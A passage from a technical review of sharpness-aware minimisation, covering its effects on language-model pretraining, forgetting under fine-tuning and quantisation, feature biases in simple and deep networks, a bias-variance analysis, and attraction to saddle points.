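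In vision transformers, the two parts contributed about equally to SAM's extra term for most of training. In language models, the part that works through the logits was far larger. The two parts also tended to point in opposing directions, so reducing sharpness through the logits could work against the other part, which is more useful.

Singh and colleagues repaired SAM by removing most of the logit effect. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. SAM computes both derivatives at the ascent point, whereas their Functional-SAM computes the logits' derivative there and the loss's derivative at the current weights. They also tried preconditioning, which rescales the ascent step for each weight using AdamW's running statistics. The table gives results for a model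 with 23.9 million parameters.

| Method | Validation loss | λ_max | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| SAM with preconditioning | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM with preconditioning | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM had by far the lowest λ_max and the worst validation loss. The repaired method had a λ_max more than twice SAM's and the best validation loss. It also had the lowest trace, so these results are compatible with a benefit from some kinds of flatness. But the trace doesn't reliably predict validation loss either, since SAM had a lower trace than AdamW and a higher validation loss.

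At 1.2 billion parameters, Functional-SAM with preconditioning reached a loss of 2.61, compared with 2.63 for AdamW, while ordinary SAM became numerically unstable. All methods ran for the same number of steps, so Functional-SAM used about twice as much computation as AdamW. No batch appeared more than once in training, so the improvement does not come from reduced memorisation of repeated examples.

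### Robustness to later changes in the weights

A flatter language model can be useful even if its predictions are no better at the end of pretraining. Developers usually change a model after that, either by fine-tuning it on new data or by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Both change the weights and can damage what the model learned earlier. Under the usual quadratic approximation of the loss, a change of a given size does less damage if the curvature in its direction is lower.

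In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens (words or word fragments), using AdamW or mini-batch SAM. The pretraining loss with SAM was similar to that with AdamW or slightly worse. They then fine-tuned the models on five data sets and measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss.

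Two models with 60 million parameters were pretrained on 192 billion tokens, one with AdamW and the other with SAM. Fine-tuning on program code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model when both had learned the new data equally well, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation and from random noise in the weights. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM.

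Watts and colleagues found that SAM still reduced forgetting when they compared models with equal pretraining loss. They controlled for loss because long pretraining makes models more fragile, so SAM could have reduced forgetting only by slowing training. They also found that curvature along the fine-tuning direction was consistently lower with SAM. The quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining, so curvature is better as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as a predictor of its exact size.

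Raising AdamW's peak learning rate or shortening its final period of learning-rate decay similarly reduced forgetting, even at settings where the change made the original model worse. The higher learning rate also lowered curvature along the fine-tuning direction. Because different interventions gave the same result, it is less likely that some other effect of SAM is responsible.

Watts and colleagues also tested a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion parameters and had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the original recipe. Before any fine-tuning, the average benchmark score was 42.9 for the SAM version and 43.2 for the other. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31% less benchmark performance than the other. It lost 22% and 35% less after fine-tuning on two other data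 sets, and 40% less after 4-bit quantisation. According to the paper's conclusion, SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a fourth data set, about music.

These results are good evidence that flatness protects a model when its weights change, but not that flatness lowers test error. The old argument for flat minima treats new data as a shift of the loss surface, which has the same effect as moving the weights. Fine-tuning and quantisation do move the weights, so the curvature along that movement matters whatever the model has learned. When the model is tested on new data, the weights stay where they are, and how the loss surface differs depends on what the model has learned from its training examples. In the experiments by Watts and colleagues, SAM made the models more robust to weight changes without improving their original predictions.

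## Biases toward particular features in simple and deep networks

SAM can make a network flatter without improving its predictions, so SAM's accuracy gains may come from another effect of its update. One candidate is the set of features, or properties of the input, that the network uses to predict the label. When several features fit the training data, the training algorithm determines how heavily the network relies on each.

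Theorists have derived SAM's biases in a simple model, the diagonal linear network, and other researchers have looked for biases in image networks. They report that SAM makes predictors sparser, lowers the rank of a network's features, and balances the learning of strong and weak features. Some of these effects can occur together, but others conflict.

### How layered weights make the path matter

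Andriushchenko and colleagues used two-layer diagonal linear networks to compare measures of sharpness. In these networks, each coefficient βⱼ is a product uⱼvⱼ. Deeper versions multiply one weight per layer. These networks can compute only the functions that linear regression can, but GD trains them differently.

If a linear regression has more coefficients than training examples, many sets of coefficients can fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the diagonal network, the gradients for uⱼ and vⱼ each contain the other weight, so a coefficient grows faster when it is already large. The final predictor therefore depends on the starting weights and the path gradient descent takes.

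Andriushchenko and Flammarion write the same model as βⱼ = pⱼ² − qⱼ², where pⱼ and qⱼ both start at a positive number α. Earlier work had shown that GD with an infinitely small learning rate then ends at

βⱼ = 2α² sinh(zⱼ)

where the vector z is a combination of the training inputs. The function sinh is nearly linear close to zero and exponential further out. With a large α, small values of z are enough to fit the data, and the result resembles linear regression. With a small α, z has to be large, and the exponential turns modest differences between its entries into large differences between coefficients. The solution then approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to predict well when only a few inputs matter.

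Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit it.

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

The smallest sum of squares is at (0.4, 0.8) and the smallest sum of absolute values at (0, 1).

### SAM in sparse regression

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that unnormalised SAM reaches the same solution that gradient descent would reach from smaller starting weights. The theorem assumes squared error, a small ρ, an infinitely small learning rate and a final solution that fits the data exactly.

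Let gⱼ be the prediction error times the j-th input, averaged over the examples. The gradient is gⱼpⱼ for pⱼ and −gⱼqⱼ for qⱼ, so SAM's uphill step multiplies pⱼ by 1 + ρgⱼ and qⱼ by 1 − ρgⱼ. At the ascent point the two gradients are approximately

gⱼpⱼ + ρgⱼ²pⱼ and −gⱼqⱼ + ρgⱼ²qⱼ

The extra terms shrink both weights at the rate ρgⱼ². This has the same effect on the final solution as a smaller α. The prediction errors also change slightly at the ascent point, but this affects only z.

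If each example has its own uphill step, the average of the squared single-example terms replaces gⱼ². Suppose two examples have terms of 1 and −1 for a coefficient. Their average is zero, so full-batch SAM does not shrink the weights, but the average of their squares is 1. For random Gaussian inputs and many more coefficients than examples, Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate that single-example perturbations have about n times the effect of full-batch ones, where n is the number of examples. This agrees with the benefit of small groups in image networks.

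One of their simulations had 20 examples and 30 inputs, only three of which mattered. Single-example SAM predicted new data better than SGD or SAM with full-batch perturbations. In another, they tuned the radius separately for each method, and full-batch SAM still improved only marginally on GD.

This result does not depend on the sharpness of the final solution. Where the model fits every example, all the single-example gradients are zero, so unnormalised SAM stops there, as GD does. The difference between them builds up during training, roughly in proportion to the training loss summed over time, so slower convergence strengthens the bias. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) had already shown that slower convergence leads to a better solution for SGD without SAM. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues,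 2023) shows that large learning rates consistently help SGD on sparse problems but can make it harder for GD to recover a sparse solution.

However, SAM's solution is not always sparser. For small enough ρ, the theorem guarantees that no starting weight effectively grows, but the weights can shrink by different amounts. With the single example (1, 2), g₂ is twice g₁, so the weights behind β₂ shrink at four times the rate. If α = 0.1 effectively falls to 0.078 for the first input and 0.037 for the second, the coefficients become (0.16, 0.92), compared with (0.10, 0.95) for GD, so SAM gives the weaker input a larger coefficient. In the simulations, the inputs are random, so single-example SAM shrinks the weights fairly evenly across the coefficients. When the shrinkage is even, a smaller α means a sparser solution.

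### Random perturbations and equal layers

Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, replace the uphill step with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every weight. They assume that the labels contain no noise, that there are enough examples to determine every coefficient, and that the inputs are rescaled to be uncorrelated. Each coefficient then has its own separate loss. If its true value is b, averaging over the noise gives

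(b − uv)² + σ²(u² + v²) + σ⁴

The middle term is ordinary weight decay. Among all pairs with the same product uv, it is smallest when u and v have equal size, and Clara and colleagues prove that these balanced pairs also have the smallest average-direction sharpness and the smallest Hessian trace. The noise quickly makes the layers equal in size. With an infinitely small learning rate, the difference u² − v² shrinks as e^(−4σ²t), whereas without noise it never changes.

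Once the layers are equal, u² + v² is 2|β|, so the penalty becomes 2σ²|β|. Minimising the loss plus this penalty moves each coefficient β towards zero by σ² and sets those smaller than σ² to zero. With σ = 0.5, true coefficients of 3 and 0.2 become 2.75 and 0. The threshold changes in deeper networks, and is about 3.1σ³ for three layers.

In this model, the same penalty produces both equal layers and sparse coefficients. The result does not show that the noise improves predictions, because in this setting fitting the data exactly recovers the true coefficients, and the shrinkage only moves the solution away from them. Clara and colleagues instead use a PAC-Bayes bound to connect sharpness to generalisation. Random perturbations also brought little improvement in image networks, so the analysis may describe a weaker method related to SAM.

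### Weak features first in classification

Logistic loss has no finite minimiser when a model can classify every training example correctly, so theorists usually study the direction β approaches as training continues forever. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) identifies this direction for SAM and shows that it leaves out most of what SAM does.

Their smallest data set is again a single example with inputs (1, 2), now with a positive label. The second input is the stronger feature because it contributes twice as much for the same coefficient. In a one-layer linear model, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2) at any weights, so SAM's uphill step changes the size of the update but not its direction. GD and SAM therefore both approach the direction (1, 2). Moon and colleagues prove that the two algorithms also approach the same direction as each other on almost every data set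 that a linear classifier can separate, for any ρ and any starting weights.

In the two-layer diagonal network, GD approaches (0, 1) and ends up relying on the strong feature alone. With normalised SAM, the path depends on how ρ compares with G, the length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. If both layers start with the same positive weights and the learning rate is infinitely small, the relative growth rates of β₁ and β₂ are proportional to

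2(1 − ρ/G) and 4(1 − 2ρ/G)

The strong feature has the higher rate without SAM, but the uphill step also reduces it more.

| Size of G | Weak feature, β₁ | Strong feature, β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Below ρ | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Between ρ and 2ρ | Grows | Shrinks |
| Between 2ρ and 3ρ | Grows faster | Grows |
| Above 3ρ | Grows | Grows faster |

G grows with the weights, so its starting value depends on the starting weights. With ρ = 1 and all starting weights equal to α, G starts at about 3.16α. The strong feature leads throughout if α is above 0.95. If α is below 0.32, all the weights shrink to zero and training fails. For some values in between, the weak feature leads first and the strong one then overtakes it. Moon and colleagues call this sequential feature amplification. With five features of strengths 4 to 8, they found that each feature had the largest coefficient in turn, from weakest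 to strongest.

For the two-feature example, solving their equations numerically with ρ = 1 and α = 0.6 gives the following path.

| Stage | β₁ | β₂ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| SAM, when the weak feature is furthest ahead | 2.2 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| GD, at the same loss | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.03 |
| SAM, when the strong feature catches up | 24 | 24 | Below 10⁻³⁰ |

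Moon and colleagues prove that if SAM's loss goes to zero and its direction converges, the limit is the same as GD's, (0, 1), because G keeps growing and ρ/G becomes negligible. But the steps shrink with the loss, so in this example no real training run would last long enough for the strong feature to catch up. Judged only by their infinite-time limits, GD and SAM would therefore look equivalent, even though any trained SAM model would rely mostly on the weak feature.

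The radius determines when the change comes. Dividing both ρ and the starting weights by 10 preserves the shape of the path but divides every coefficient by 100. The strong feature then catches up early in training, at a loss of about 0.39, and the weak feature's lead would have little effect on the finished model.

Another version of SAM moves every weight by the same amount ρ in its uphill step. In this version, the starting weights can change even the solution that training converges to. Any weight that starts below ρ shrinks to zero, so if the weak feature's weight starts above ρ and the strong feature's weight starts below it, the network relies on the weak feature permanently.

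The theory of the early phase covers one training example and continuous time, although simulations with several examples, deeper diagonal networks and discrete steps behaved similarly. Moon and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on the MNIST digits and mapped which pixels influenced the predictions. Faint and background pixels had relatively more influence in networks trained with SAM than in those trained with GD. The maps fit the theory qualitatively, but relying on the background is not obviously an advantage.

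### Learning harder features better

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, looked for a similar effect in networks that learn their own features. SGD tends to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect others that also predict it. This can cause errors on new data where the simple feature no longer predicts the label.

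The experiments used four image data sets, each with two labelled features that are correlated in the training images. In Waterbirds, for example, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. CIFAR-MNIST pairs CIFAR images with handwritten digits, and FMNIST-MNIST pairs pictures of clothing with digits. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the features are hair colour and gender.

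After training, Springer and colleagues kept the network's last-layer representation fixed and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict each feature from it. The probe's data contained every combination of the two features equally often, so the probe could not use one feature to predict the other. They called a feature easy or hard according to how well the probe predicted it from networks trained with SGD. The table gives mean errors over four runs, in per cent.

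| Data set | Test error, SGD / SAM | Easy feature, SGD / SAM | Hard feature, SGD / SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4.7 / 4.3 | 10.9 / 8.7 | 20.9 / 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 5.2 / 4.6 | 11.7 / 7.8 | 21.8 / 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 12.7 / 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 0.5 / 0.0 | 5.8 / 0.3 | 11.6 / 10.5 |

The hard feature was easier to decode after SAM in all four cases. The evidence is strongest for CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, because on the other two data sets the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. On those other two data sets, SAM also improved the easy feature more than the hard one. A general improvement in features would explain that pattern at least as well as a shift in learning from easy features to hard ones.

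To study the cause, Springer and colleagues built a toy problem with an easy feature (a straight line) and a hard one (a spiral), each of which predicts the label perfectly. The network's output is v₁Φ₁ + v₂Φ₂, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are what the network has learned about the easy and hard features, and v₁ and v₂ are last-layer weights. They simplified SAM so that the uphill step changed only v₁ and v₂, although the update still changed every weight.

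The uphill step lowers v₁ most when Φ₁ is already large and correct. Suppose that for a positive example v₁ = v₂ = 1, Φ₁ = 3 and Φ₂ = 1. With ρ = 0.5, the step lowers v₁ to 0.53 and v₂ to 0.84, which has two consequences:

- The output falls from 4 to 2.4, so the example no longer looks solved. Under logistic loss, its weight in the gradient rises from 0.018 to 0.082.
- The gradient that reaches each feature is proportional to its last-layer weight, so the hard feature now receives more of the update than the easy one.

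Together, these multiply the hard feature's update by about 3.8 and the easy feature's by about 2.4.

Springer and colleagues then added each effect to SGD separately. Each lowered the probing error for the spiral, and together they matched simplified SAM. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that ordinary SAM spreads the gradient more evenly over the examples and gives more weight to those the hard feature fits poorly. They could not check the other effect on these datasets because a real network does not keep its features in separate units.

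This is good evidence for the mechanism in the toy problem, and reasonable evidence that part of it operates in image networks. Springer and colleagues offer the mechanism mainly to explain why SAM helps when the data change after training. It may contribute less to accuracy on ordinary test images, where the easy feature still predicts the label.

### Features of lower rank

Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, measured how many dimensions a network's internal features occupy. They collected a layer's activations over many images and defined the feature rank as the number of principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variation) needed to account for 99% of the variance. The table compares published ImageNet models trained with and without SAM.

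| Network | Halfway through the network, standard / SAM | Three quarters of the way, standard / SAM | Last block, standard / SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer B/16 | 412 / 346 | 467 / 426 | 680 / 617 |
| Vision transformer B/32 | 390 / 362 | 484 / 440 | 672 / 654 |
| MLP-Mixer B/16 | 425 / 369 | 301 / 477 | 695 / 620 |

SAM lowered the rank everywhere except at one point in the MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention layers. In ResNets trained on three smaller data sets, the rank was lower throughout training and kept falling as the radius ρ increased. Test error fell at first and then rose, so beyond the best radius both rank and accuracy fell.

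"Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features" traces why SAM lowers feature rank in a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units, trained to imitate one with three. SAM reduced the feature rank from 19 to 4. At the largest perturbation radius, only 10 of the 100 units responded to any training example.

With squared error and one example at a time, the gradient penalty of normalised SAM is approximately ρ|r|·‖∇f‖, where r is the prediction error and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The derivative of the output with respect to a unit's output weight is the unit's activation, so ‖∇f‖ grows with the activations. Reducing the penalty therefore pushes down the input of every active unit. If fitting the data does not push a unit's input back up, it eventually falls below zero on every example and the unit switches off. This pressure is proportional to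 the error, so it is strongest early in training.

In these experiments the total weight norm grew with ρ, because SAM turned units off by making their inputs negative rather than shrinking their weights to zero, as weight decay would. By contrast, the random perturbations that Clara and colleagues studied are exactly equivalent to weight decay in a two-layer diagonal network.

In deep networks, units switching off only partly explains why SAM lowers the rank. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share of active units in the last block fell from 100% to 77% at the largest radius. In a vision transformer, SAM lowered the rank without reducing the number of active units, mostly because the attention layers added fewer dimensions.

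Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether low rank itself improves predictions by training networks to match photographs with captions and forcing the final features through a narrow linear layer. The error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction of matching and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other, whereas SAM lowered these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. They conclude that low rank is a useful side effect, for example because it makes searching and compressing features more efficient, and that it does not explain the gain in accuracy. A narrow final layer might remove different dimensions from those SAM removes, so the experiment is stronger evidence against low rank in general as the explanation than against the removal of the particular dimensions SAM removes.

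### Sparser, lower rank and more balanced

In a diagonal linear network, "sparser" and "lower rank" mean the same thing, because the rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its non-zero entries. In a ReLU network they can differ. Units that switch off on every example lower the rank, but if each unit responds to a different few examples, activations can be sparse while the rank stays high. Rank can also fall with no change in the number of active units, as it does in the vision transformer.

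"Balanced" has two meanings in this literature. Clara and colleagues use it to mean that the layers have equal weights, which goes together with sparsity. Springer and colleagues use it to mean that the network learns easy and hard features more evenly. This second meaning conflicts with sparsity in a diagonal network, because a predictor cannot rely on one coefficient and on several at once. It is also in tension with Chang and Khanna's claim that SAM favours simple solutions.

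The data, the loss and the training time determine which tendency prevails. With squared error and many random inputs, single-example SAM ends at a sparser solution, but with the single example (1, 2), the same formula gives a less sparse one. With logistic loss, SAM can favour the weak feature for a long time and still have the same sparse limit as GD.

Learning features evenly is easier to reconcile with low feature rank. Representing two binary features takes only two dimensions, so a network could learn both well and still use far fewer dimensions than the hundreds in the table. SAM may remove redundant dimensions while strengthening a neglected feature. The ResNet experiments give this idea some support, since SAM's lower-rank features also worked better for classifying images from a different data set. A direct test would measure rank and probing error in the same networks.

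The timing of SAM's effect is harder to explain. In the diagonal network with squared error, SAM's bias builds up fastest while the loss is high, and switching to GD afterwards preserves it. But in deep networks, Zhou and colleagues found by switching methods that the last part of training matters most. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where a network that switched from SAM to SGD at any point in the first 70% of training was no more accurate than one trained only with SGD. They could reproduce the benefit of starting SAM late in a diagonal network, but only by raising ρ from 0.175 to 10, because the gradients had almost vanished by then.

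The reweighting that Springer and colleagues describe fits this timing better than a preference established early in training, because it acts at every step and can affect examples the network already classifies correctly. However, they did not test whether it works late in training.

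## The bias-variance account

SAM may favour certain features, which would affect which solution a network reaches. Behdin and Mazumder instead study how much of the true pattern and how much of the noise each algorithm has learned by the time training stops. In their convex models, SAM learns both the pattern and the noise faster than GD. In their non-convex model, GD's error grows without limit, while SAM's can stay bounded. The property that keeps SAM's error bounded can also hold SAM at a saddle point, which other researchers regard as a defect.

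### Splitting the prediction error

Suppose each training label yᵢ is a true value yᵢ* plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². If f(w; xᵢ) is the model's prediction for input xᵢ, Behdin and Mazumder define the error of the weights w as

Error(w) = E[(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ* − f(w; xᵢ))²]

Here n is the number of training examples, and E averages over the noise in the training labels while the inputs stay fixed. The error is the sum of two parts:

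Bias² = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ* − E[f(w; xᵢ)])²

Variance = (1/n) Σᵢ E[(f(w; xᵢ) − E[f(w; xᵢ)])²]

Bias and variance are defined over many training runs on the same inputs, with fresh noise in the labels each time. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is the spread of the predictions across runs.

This error is measured only on the training inputs. It is low when a model recovers the true values behind the noisy labels it was trained on, which is not the same as predicting well on new inputs.

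### Bias and variance after k steps

The first model is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is the sum of the units' outputs. Behdin and Mazumder assume that each unit stays on or off for the same training examples throughout the steps they analyse. The network is then linear in its weights, so squared error gives a quadratic loss with a fixed Hessian. The results also cover ordinary linear regression. The analysis uses full-batch, unnormalised SAM.

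Take one eigenvector of the Hessian, with eigenvalue d, and let v be the distance along it from the weights that fit the noisy labels. The gradient is dv, so a GD step multiplies v by 1 − ηd. SAM first moves uphill to v + ρdv, where the gradient is d(1 + ρd)v, so its step multiplies v by 1 − ηd − ηρd². After k steps, the fraction q of the original distance that remains is

GD: q = (1 − ηd)^k

SAM: q = (1 − ηd − ηρd²)^k

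By then the algorithm has learned a fraction 1 − q of both the signal and the noise in the labels along that direction. Let S be the squared size of the signal there, the part of the true pattern that the starting weights miss. Up to a factor of 1/n, the squared bias is q²S and the variance is (1 − q)²σ².

If SAM's single-step factor lies between 0 and 1 in every direction, SAM's q is smaller than GD's, so SAM has lower bias and higher variance at every step. The table shows the two algorithms after 10 steps with d = 1, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

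| Algorithm | Factor per step | Remaining fraction q | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.122 S | 0.424 σ² |
| SAM | 0.85 | 0.197 | 0.039 S | 0.645 σ² |

SAM's total error is lower than GD's if S is more than about 2.7 times σ², but only at first, because the bias shrinks and the variance grows as training continues. With S = 10σ², SAM has the lower error for the first 18 steps, and GD does from the 19th. Eventually both algorithms fit the noise completely and have an error of σ².

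### Whether the convex benefit is more than speed

In this example, SAM's only advantage is speed. GD needs about 15 steps to get as far as SAM does in 10, and GD with a learning rate of 0.15 would match SAM at every step. If each algorithm stopped at its best step, both would reach the same lowest error. With S = 10σ², SAM would reach it after about 15 steps and GD after about 23.

With several directions, SAM is no longer equivalent to faster GD, because it speeds up steep directions more than shallow ones. If the example has a second direction with d = 0.1, SAM learns 80% of the steep direction and 10% of the shallow one in 10 steps. GD takes 15 steps to learn 79% of the steep direction, and by then it has learned 14% of the shallow one, where its variance is about twice SAM's. If the shallow direction contains mostly noise, SAM's path is better, but if it contains useful signal, GD's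 extra progress there is an advantage.

Chang and Khanna derive a similar change in effective curvature and describe SAM's dynamics as fundamentally different from SGD's. In this convex model, GD and SAM take different paths but reach exactly the same solution if they start from the same weights and run to convergence.

Behdin and Mazumder also give conditions under which SAM's total error is guaranteed to be lower for a limited number of steps. The signal must be at least as large as the noise, and the eigenvalues must satisfy two inequalities, which together require the largest eigenvalue to be less than √2 times the smallest positive one. Their illustrations use a largest eigenvalue of 1 and a smallest of 0.8 or 0.95. When the eigenvalues are that close, SAM speeds up every direction by nearly the same amount, so the guarantee is mostly about speed. In neural networks, the eigenvalues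 typically differ by orders of magnitude.

Their simulations give some evidence of a benefit beyond speed. They ran GD and SAM for 500 steps on linear regression problems with 60 examples and 100 coefficients, measured the error on 600 new noiseless examples, and recorded the lowest error each algorithm reached. With little noise, the two did about equally well. With moderate noise, SAM's best error was lower, and with a lot of noise it was higher. A difference in speed alone would not change the best error, provided GD had reached its best by step 500. The radius was small in these runs, so SAM's steps in the steepest direction were only about 8% longer than GD's.

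Faster training is a poor explanation for SAM's results on images. Foret and colleagues gave SGD twice as many epochs on CIFAR, and SAM still had lower test error. Without label noise, the error that Behdin and Mazumder define is the average squared error on the training set, so their result that SAM beats GD at every step in this case means that SAM fits the training data sooner. This cannot explain a difference in test accuracy between two networks that both fit their training data.

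The link with flatness is also weaker than it looks. Behdin and Mazumder define sharpness as the largest rise in expected loss within a small distance of the average weights, and prove that SAM's solutions are less sharp than GD's early in training. But the Hessian in this model is the same everywhere, so GD and SAM always have the same λ_max. SAM's solution is less sharp because it is closer to the minimum, where the slope is gentler. In the one-direction example with a signal of size 1, sharpness within a distance of 0.1 after 10 steps is 0.040 for GD and 0.025 for SAM, and curvature contributes only 0.005 to each.

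### Negative curvature in kernel regression

The second model is kernel regression, which predicts the label of an input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. The matrix of similarities between training inputs usually has no negative eigenvalues, in which case the results are much the same as before. Behdin and Mazumder also allow indefinite kernels, whose matrices can have negative eigenvalues, for example because the observations are noisy.

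The sum's weights provably move exactly as if SAM were running on a quadratic function whose Hessian is the similarity matrix. Without noise, the true solution is a stationary point of this function, and it is a saddle point if the matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

When d is negative, GD multiplies the distance from the saddle point by 1 + η|d| at every step, so the weights move away ever faster. SAM's factor is

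1 + η|d| − ηρd² = 1 + η|d|(1 − ρ|d|)

This factor is below 1 only if ρ|d| is greater than 1, and it must also stay above −1, which limits the learning rate. In a direction of negative curvature, uphill is towards the saddle point. If ρ|d| exceeds 1, the uphill step carries the weights past the saddle point. Downhill from there leads farther from the saddle point, but SAM applies that downhill step to the original weights, which are on the opposite side, so it moves them closer to the saddle point.

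The table shows the effect after 10 steps with d = −2 and η = 0.1. The last two columns give the multiples of S and σ².

| Algorithm | ρ\|d\| | Factor per step | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 27.0 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

SAM's error therefore stays bounded only if ρ is at least 1/|d| for every negative eigenvalue d. The negative eigenvalue closest to zero determines this lower bound, so a single slightly negative eigenvalue can make the required ρ very large. If ρ is too small, SAM also diverges, but more slowly than GD.

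Behdin and Mazumder plot a theoretical error curve for noisy labels and compare its shape with that of a real network. They set ρ|d| to 1 for the theoretical curve, as in the third row of the table. The gradient at the ascent point is then zero in the corresponding direction, so SAM never moves along it. SAM avoids noise there by learning nothing, while GD's error grows by a small factor at every step.

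A deeper problem with the comparison is that a network's training loss falls as it memorises noisy labels, whereas GD's training loss in the kernel model grows without limit. In directions where d is negative, each GD step multiplies the remaining training error by the same 1 + η|d|. GD's unbounded variance in this model is therefore a failure of optimisation that would be visible in the training loss.

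### Attraction to saddle points

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, study the same contraction and treat it as a defect. An optimiser should leave a saddle point of the training loss, because the directions of negative curvature lead to lower loss. They prove that a saddle point with one negative eigenvalue λ attracts unnormalised SAM if ρ is at least 1/|λ|. In the conference version, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) require ρ to be strictly greater than 1/|λ|, which is more accurate because, as the table shows, SAM does not move along the direction of negative curvature when ρ equals 1/|λ|.

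Their simplest example is the function x² − y², which has a saddle point at the origin and a curvature of −2 along y. With ρ = 1 and a start at (−3, −0.01), GD moves away along y and the loss keeps falling, while SAM converges to the origin. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step would multiply y by 1.2 under GD and by 0.8 under SAM, the same factors as in the table above. The factor of 0.8 is a success in the kernel model, where the true solution lies at the saddle point, but a failure here, where the saddle point is not a useful solution.

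Kim and colleagues also ran both algorithms on the Beale function, a standard test problem with two variables. GD reached the global minimum, but SAM stopped at a saddle point. The gradients at the weights and at the ascent point kept switching between pointing the same way and opposite ways, as one would expect if the uphill step kept crossing the saddle.

Normalisation makes the condition easier to meet, because it divides ρ by the gradient's norm, which is small near a saddle point. With ρ = 0.05 and a gradient norm of 0.01, the effective multiplier is 5, so any curvature below −0.2 is enough. This fits the trapping that Compagnoni and colleagues observed near a saddle point. Maxima can also attract SAM. *Monge SAM* (2025) gives the example of a maximum with curvature −3 in both directions and a multiplier of 0.35, which meets the condition because 0.35 × 3 is 1.05.

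Kim and colleagues calculate that SAM spreads out from a saddle point more slowly than SGD, even with mini-batch noise, which helps an optimiser escape. The gap grows with ρ. Their calculation differentiates through the uphill step, which the practical update does not do. Leaving out that derivative halves the initial difference, but SAM is still slower. They tested the prediction on a network with two weights, starting 1,000 runs near a line of saddle points. SGD reached the global minima, while most SAM runs with ρ = 0.1 stayed near the saddle points.

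The theory also predicts that momentum and small batches help SAM escape. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 512 and no batch normalisation or data augmentation, momentum raised SGD's test accuracy by about 5 percentage points and SAM's by more than 20. The table shows SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with normalisation and augmentation restored.

| Radius ρ | No momentum | Momentum 0.9 | Momentum 0.95 |
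|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.77 | 94.99 | 94.94 |
| 0.1 | 92.29 | 94.84 | 95.08 |
| 0.5 | 86.20 | 88.76 | 91.98 |

Momentum matters more at larger radii, as the theory predicts. However, the evidence consists of losses and accuracies. Kim and colleagues do not report the curvature these networks had reached when training stopped, and momentum could help for other reasons.

Other researchers have presented SAM as a way to escape saddle points. *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2022) proposes it for classes with few training examples, where ordinary training can end in regions of negative curvature. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that the most negative eigenvalue stayed small compared with λ_max throughout SAM training, and that a large ρ led to a point close to a true minimum. These findings need not contradict the theory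 of attraction, because a network may rarely approach a saddle point during ordinary training and still be unable to leave if it starts right beside one.

SAM helps most in networks trained with momentum and mini-batches, so permanent trapping is probably rare there. This also weakens the kernel explanation, because SAM's bounded error in the kernel model and its trapping at saddle points both require ρ|d| to exceed 1. We cannot assume that real networks meet this condition only when it helps.

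### Experiments with deep networks

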